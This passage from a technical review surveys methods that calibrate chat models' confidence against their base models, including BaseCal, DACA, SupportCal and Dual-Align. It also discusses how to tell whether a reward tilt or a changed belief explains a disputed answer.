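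They used the same split to test how much of the damage to calibration comes from learning a format. They trained the 7B Llama base model on a toy task, picking the option that matched a given word. In one DPO run, both replies in each pair named the same option, but the preferred reply was "(A)" and the rejected one "It's (A)". In another, the two replies had the same format but different letters. They then tested the models on MMLU, which is unrelated to the toy task. Training on format alone left accuracy, confidence and calibration close to those of the base model when given solved examples. Training on the choice of letter made the model overconfident, more so with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning.

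A model can become overconfident about facts without learning anything about them, and a change of format doesn't necessarily cause this. But the preferred and rejected formats were about as neutral as two phrasings can be. The experiment doesn't test a reward for warmth or caution, which would be much more likely to favour some answer options over others.

They also followed two chat models through their training. In Zephyr, built from Mistral 7B, confidence on MMLU stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply with DPO. In a model trained from Llama 7B, it rose during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. So Zephyr's checkpoint before DPO would have been about as well calibrated as the base model, and probably easier to test with a chat prompt.

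A base model's score on a lettered test also weakly predicts how its chat version will perform elsewhere. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found only a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on tests like MMLU and their chat versions' scores on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions. A better predictor was how often the base model picked the better of two written replies of similar length. On a test of following complex instructions, this rate correlated at 0.91 with the chat versions' scores. Both results compare whole models, so they don't show whether a base model and its chat version hold the same answer to a particular question.

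### Having the base model rate the chat model's answer

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, let the chat model write its answer and then feed the question and the answer to the base model. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the $T$ tokens of the answer:

$$c(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

They tested this on four sets of free-answer questions and on MMLU. The table shows the ECE for three of the five, first with the chat model's own token probabilities and then with the base model's.

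| Chat model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 → 0.031 | 0.453 → 0.246 | 0.107 → 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 → 0.112 | 0.556 → 0.316 | 0.257 → 0.039 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 → 0.027 | 0.440 → 0.230 | 0.247 → 0.047 |

The base model's probabilities were much better calibrated in every case, but a large error remained on Natural Questions (real search queries). Some of that error may come from averaging over tokens, which can make a longer answer look more certain whichever model is used.

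The method has no special rule for questions on which the base model would have answered differently. If the base model gives 0.55 to option A and 0.35 to option B, and the chat model answers B, the confidence is 0.35. That low value is a sensible warning if preference training pushed the chat model away from a true answer, but it is unfair if later training taught the chat model something the base model did not know. The score can't distinguish these two cases, though a low value does flag the question for review.

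Running a second model doubles much of the computation, so Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the chat model's final-layer activations to the base model's. The mapped activations go through the base model's output layer to give the confidence. Training the map requires questions but not their correct answers. With the map, the average ECE over all five datasets and three models was 0.186, compared with 0.164 when the base model rated the answers. The map worked about as well on datasets it had not been trained on, whereas a temperature fitted with correct answers got noticeably worse on new datasets.

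Tan and colleagues conclude that chat training does not entirely destroy the information needed for calibration. This would matter for the question of belief if the map also restored the base model's ranking of options, since the chat model would then still contain its earlier assessment in an easily readable form. But the mapped probabilities can be well calibrated on average even if many of the rankings are wrong. The map gives a probability for every option, so an evaluator could check whether it restores the base model's ranking without new data, by counting how often the two rankings match on questions where the chat and base models disagree.

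### Fitting one temperature

The third use keeps the chat model's probabilities and divides its log-probabilities by a temperature $\tau$, which the evaluator chooses to bring them close to the base model's. He and colleagues proposed an early version. If $p_i$ is the base model's probability for option $i$ and $q_i(\tau)$ the chat model's after rescaling, the aim is to minimise the KL divergence over a set of questions:

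$$\min_{\tau>0}\;\sum_{x}\sum_i p_i(x)\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x,\tau)}$$

They used only five questions per task. They arranged these in all 120 possible orders, each time using the first four as solved examples and comparing the two models on the last. On Llama 2 70B Chat, this was the only method they tried that improved calibration on all seven tasks. A temperature fitted directly to the five correct answers was unreliable, as expected with so few. A fixed temperature of 2.5, from Kadavath and colleagues, was a strong alternative, but the best temperature varied a lot between tasks.

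Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that this objective can overcorrect and leave the chat model underconfident. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), minimises the same divergence but leaves out every question on which the two models rank different options first.

Their argument for dropping these questions starts from an ideal case. Suppose the base model is perfectly calibrated, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy, and that rescaling gives the chat model the same average confidence. The gap between the chat model's confidence and its accuracy is then just the difference between the two models' accuracies. On questions where the models agree, they are right or wrong together. So the whole gap comes from the share $\pi$ of questions where they disagree:

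$$\bigl|\text{confidence}-\text{accuracy}\bigr|=\pi\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}^{\text{base}}_{\text{disagree}}-\text{accuracy}^{\text{chat}}_{\text{disagree}}\bigr|$$

If the models disagree on 30% of the questions, and on those the chat model is right 50% of the time and the base model 20%, the chat model ends up 9 percentage points underconfident. The paper calls this gap the ECE, but its proof compares overall averages, while ECE compares groups of answers with similar confidence, so the true ECE can be larger. The gap is also zero if the models are equally accurate on the disputed questions, for example if each is right on 35% of them.

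A second argument concerns the temperature itself. Take two options, where the chat model gives A 90% and the base model gives it 30%. Raising the temperature brings the 90% down towards 50% but never below it, so the best fit is an infinite temperature. Luo and colleagues claim that this happens whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than $1/k$ of the probability, where $k$ is the number of options. With two options that is right. With more it is too broad, as one can see from the exact condition in Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*. Let $z_i$ be the chat model's log-probability for option $i$, up to a constant. For a single question, the best temperature is finite if

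$$\sum_i p_i z_i>\frac1k\sum_i z_i$$

Suppose the chat model's values for four options are 4, 3, 0 and 0, which correspond to about 71%, 26%, 1% and 1%, and the base model gives 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%. The base model gives the chat model's choice less than 25%, but the chat model's values average 2.9 when weighted by the base model's probabilities, which is above their unweighted average of 1.75. The best temperature is about 2.5, which changes the chat model's probabilities to 48%, 32%, 10% and 10%. So a disputed question doesn't always push the temperature to infinity. But even at the best temperature, the option that the base model favours by more than three to one stays in second place.

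### How well the temperature methods calibrate

DACA calibrates well. On MMLU it lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086 and that of Llama 3 70B from 0.129 to 0.078. Luo and colleagues also fitted temperatures to correct answers, which gave 0.097 and 0.084, though they had few such answers for each subject. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA worked on each stage of Tulu 3 8B, lowering the ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 for the supervised fine-tuned model and from 0.251 to 0.054 for the DPO model.

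GPT-4o's own base model is not available, so Luo and colleagues used small base models from other developers. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.080 with Llama 3 8B. None of these models can be used to find out what GPT-4o would have answered before OpenAI's preference training. They probably help because they give lower confidence on hard questions, which indicates how far GPT-4o's confidence should come down on average. Successfully calibrating a chat model against a base model is therefore not evidence that the procedure has removed a reward tilt.

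SupportCal, from a different group, tries to use the questions that DACA drops, which are those where the base and chat versions disagree. Across a wide range of models, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Adding about half of these questions back into the fit improved calibration, but adding all of them undid much of the gain.

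The method therefore gives each disputed question a weight between 0 and 1. It divides the base model's probability for the chat model's choice by the base model's probability for the answer it rates most likely. If these are 0.36 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.8. The method then averages the same ratio over one to four base models from other families or sizes, and multiplies the first ratio by this average. An average of 0.5 would give a weight of 0.4. Questions on which the models agree keep a weight of 1.

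Averaged over 12 chat models on MedMCQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal. Averaged over seven models on MathQA, it was 0.264, 0.078 and 0.057, respectively. A method that uses no base model and only averages the chat model's answers over different orders of the options had an ECE of 0.075 on MathQA, but a much worse 0.180 on MedMCQA.

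These weights are weak evidence about which disputed answers to trust. A high weight means that several base models support the chat model's choice, but Luo and colleagues select the group of other base models that gives the chat model's choices the most support on average, so the procedure favours agreement from the start. Weights based only on the target's own base model are not reliable either. For Qwen2.5 14B on MathQA, weighting by that model's ratio alone gave an ECE of 0.084, worse than the 0.061 from dropping the disputed questions.

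*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as DACA, uses the logit lens to compare the models' option probabilities layer by layer. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version gave the same answer, the probabilities stayed close in every layer, and the chat model was just more confident at the end. The probabilities diverged suddenly at an intermediate layer when the answers differed.

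Dual-Align locates this layer for each question, then uses an entropy to measure how evenly the chosen answer's score is spread over the layers from there on. It fits a temperature to match both the base model's final probabilities and its entropy, giving the entropy more weight on questions where the jump is larger. On MMLU, Dual-Align reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.029 and that of Gemma 3 27B from 0.238 to 0.052. DACA reduced them to 0.078 and 0.168.

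The paper fairly describes the sudden divergence as a change in the model's decision process. But two models that end with different answers must diverge at some layer, and either a new fact or a trained preference could cause this. A jump at an intermediate layer does make a change of wording in the last layers less likely. To tell a new fact from a preference, a researcher would have to compare the jump on questions where raters plausibly dislike one option with the jump on questions where they have no reason to prefer any option.

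### What happens to the disputed questions

A trained preference can be mistaken for disbelief only on questions where training has changed how the model ranks the options. On these questions, the base and chat models choose different answers, or at least rank the lower options differently.

| Method | Treatment of questions where the models disagree | Answer the evaluator ends up with |
|---|---|---|
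| Base model alone | None needed, since only one model answers | The base model's |
| BaseCal | The chat model's answer gets the base model's probability | The chat model's |
| Early temperature fit | They count as much as any other question | The chat model's |
| DACA | They have no influence on the temperature | The chat model's |
| SupportCal | They count less if base models find the chat model's choice implausible | The chat model's |
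| Dual-Align | The fit puts more weight on the later layers' entropy | The chat model's |

A single temperature cannot change how the options rank, so all four temperature methods leave accuracy unchanged. Their developers consider this an advantage because it preserves the improvements from chat training. But it also means the methods cannot show whether an option's low rank comes from a trained preference or from the model's estimate that the option is false. DACA fits its temperature on questions without this ambiguity, then applies it to questions that have it.

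### Limits of the base model as a standard

Thus, of the three uses, only scoring with the base model alone could reverse a distorted ranking. The new ranking may or may not be closer to what the chat model represents as true.

The base model's probabilities follow what people write, including their mistakes. When a misconception is common in print, both models may rank it first, and DACA will then treat the question as reliable. Good calibration on MMLU or MedMCQA gives little protection against this, because exam questions are not selected for popular errors. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are selected that way, Evans and colleagues found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. An evaluator who replaced the chat model's answers with the base model's would bring back the misconceptions on the questions where style and truth are hardest to separate.

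A second weakness is the format, because a small base model may fail to answer by letter even when the prompt includes solved examples. If its answers differ from those of its chat version, the reason may be only that chat training taught the chat model to use letters. Scoring full sentences avoids the letters but reintroduces the effects of answer length and competing wordings, so it is worth running both methods. If the base model scores the same option highest under both, the format is less likely to explain the disagreement.

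A base model may also have picked up the phrasing that raters reward, even without any preference training of its own. Developers can include dialogues, instructions and exam-style questions in pre-training data, and some web text now comes from chat models. If a base model has learned the phrasing from such text, the difference between it and the chat version would understate the tilt. An older base model would have less of this problem, but it would know less and belong to a different family.

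Later training can also change which facts a model has learned, because developers can include factual material in it. Format and prompts may explain some of the differences in accuracy between base and chat versions. When the base model and the chat model rank different options first, the base model's ranking may reflect only its own estimate.

For most closed models, evaluators cannot try these methods with the matching base model, because developers seldom release it. Tan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Evaluators can use another developer's base model to detect that a closed model is too confident, as with GPT-4o, but not to find out how the closed model ranked the options before its preference training.

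### One disputed question, read three ways

Suppose a test asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Option A, "You may damage your joints, so be careful", is false but sounds responsible. Option B, "Nothing in particular", is true and blunt. With solved examples in the prompt, the base model gives B 65% of the probability the two options share. The chat model gives the letter A 70%, and its written answer also names A. (The numbers are invented.)

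If the base model were the reference model and training were ideal with $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of about 0.15 would explain the reversal, which means that 54% of raters prefer A. But the same three readings would appear if later training had taught the chat model the misconception, or if the base model had chosen B only because it handles letters badly. Other patterns leave other explanations open:

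| Base model | Chat model's letter | Written answer | Explanations that remain | Test that would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | Reward tilt, a changed belief, or the base model's trouble with letters | Swap the tone of the options, and score the checkpoint from before preference training |
| B | A | B | The letter came from a point where the model would write something else, or the model reached B by reasoning | Ask for a bare letter, and read the probabilities after "The correct answer is" |
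| B | B | A | A reward for caution in full replies, reasoning that led to A, or a grading error | Check the reply by hand, and forbid reasoning |
| B | A | Refusal | A trained refusal, together with any of the explanations in the first row | Ask for the same fact in a setting that does not prompt a refusal, then test as in the first row |
| A | A | A | A shared false belief, or a misconception that is common in print | Ask both models to use the fact in another task |

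In the first row, the evaluator could rewrite A as "You get arthritis" and B as "Nothing in particular, though anyone in pain should see a doctor". If the chat model then prefers B, its earlier choice probably depended on tone. If it still prefers A, tone is a less likely cause, but raters may have disliked B's claim regardless of its wording.

The earlier checkpoint helps with that case. If it already ranks A first, preference training did not cause the reversal. If it ranks B first, preference training did, but it could have done so by changing the model's belief or by penalising the claim. The evaluator could then ask the chat model to correct an essay that says cracking knuckles damages the joints. If the model corrects this error, it still has the right information and can use it. If it doesn't, it may believe the error, or it may be avoiding the same unwelcome statement again.
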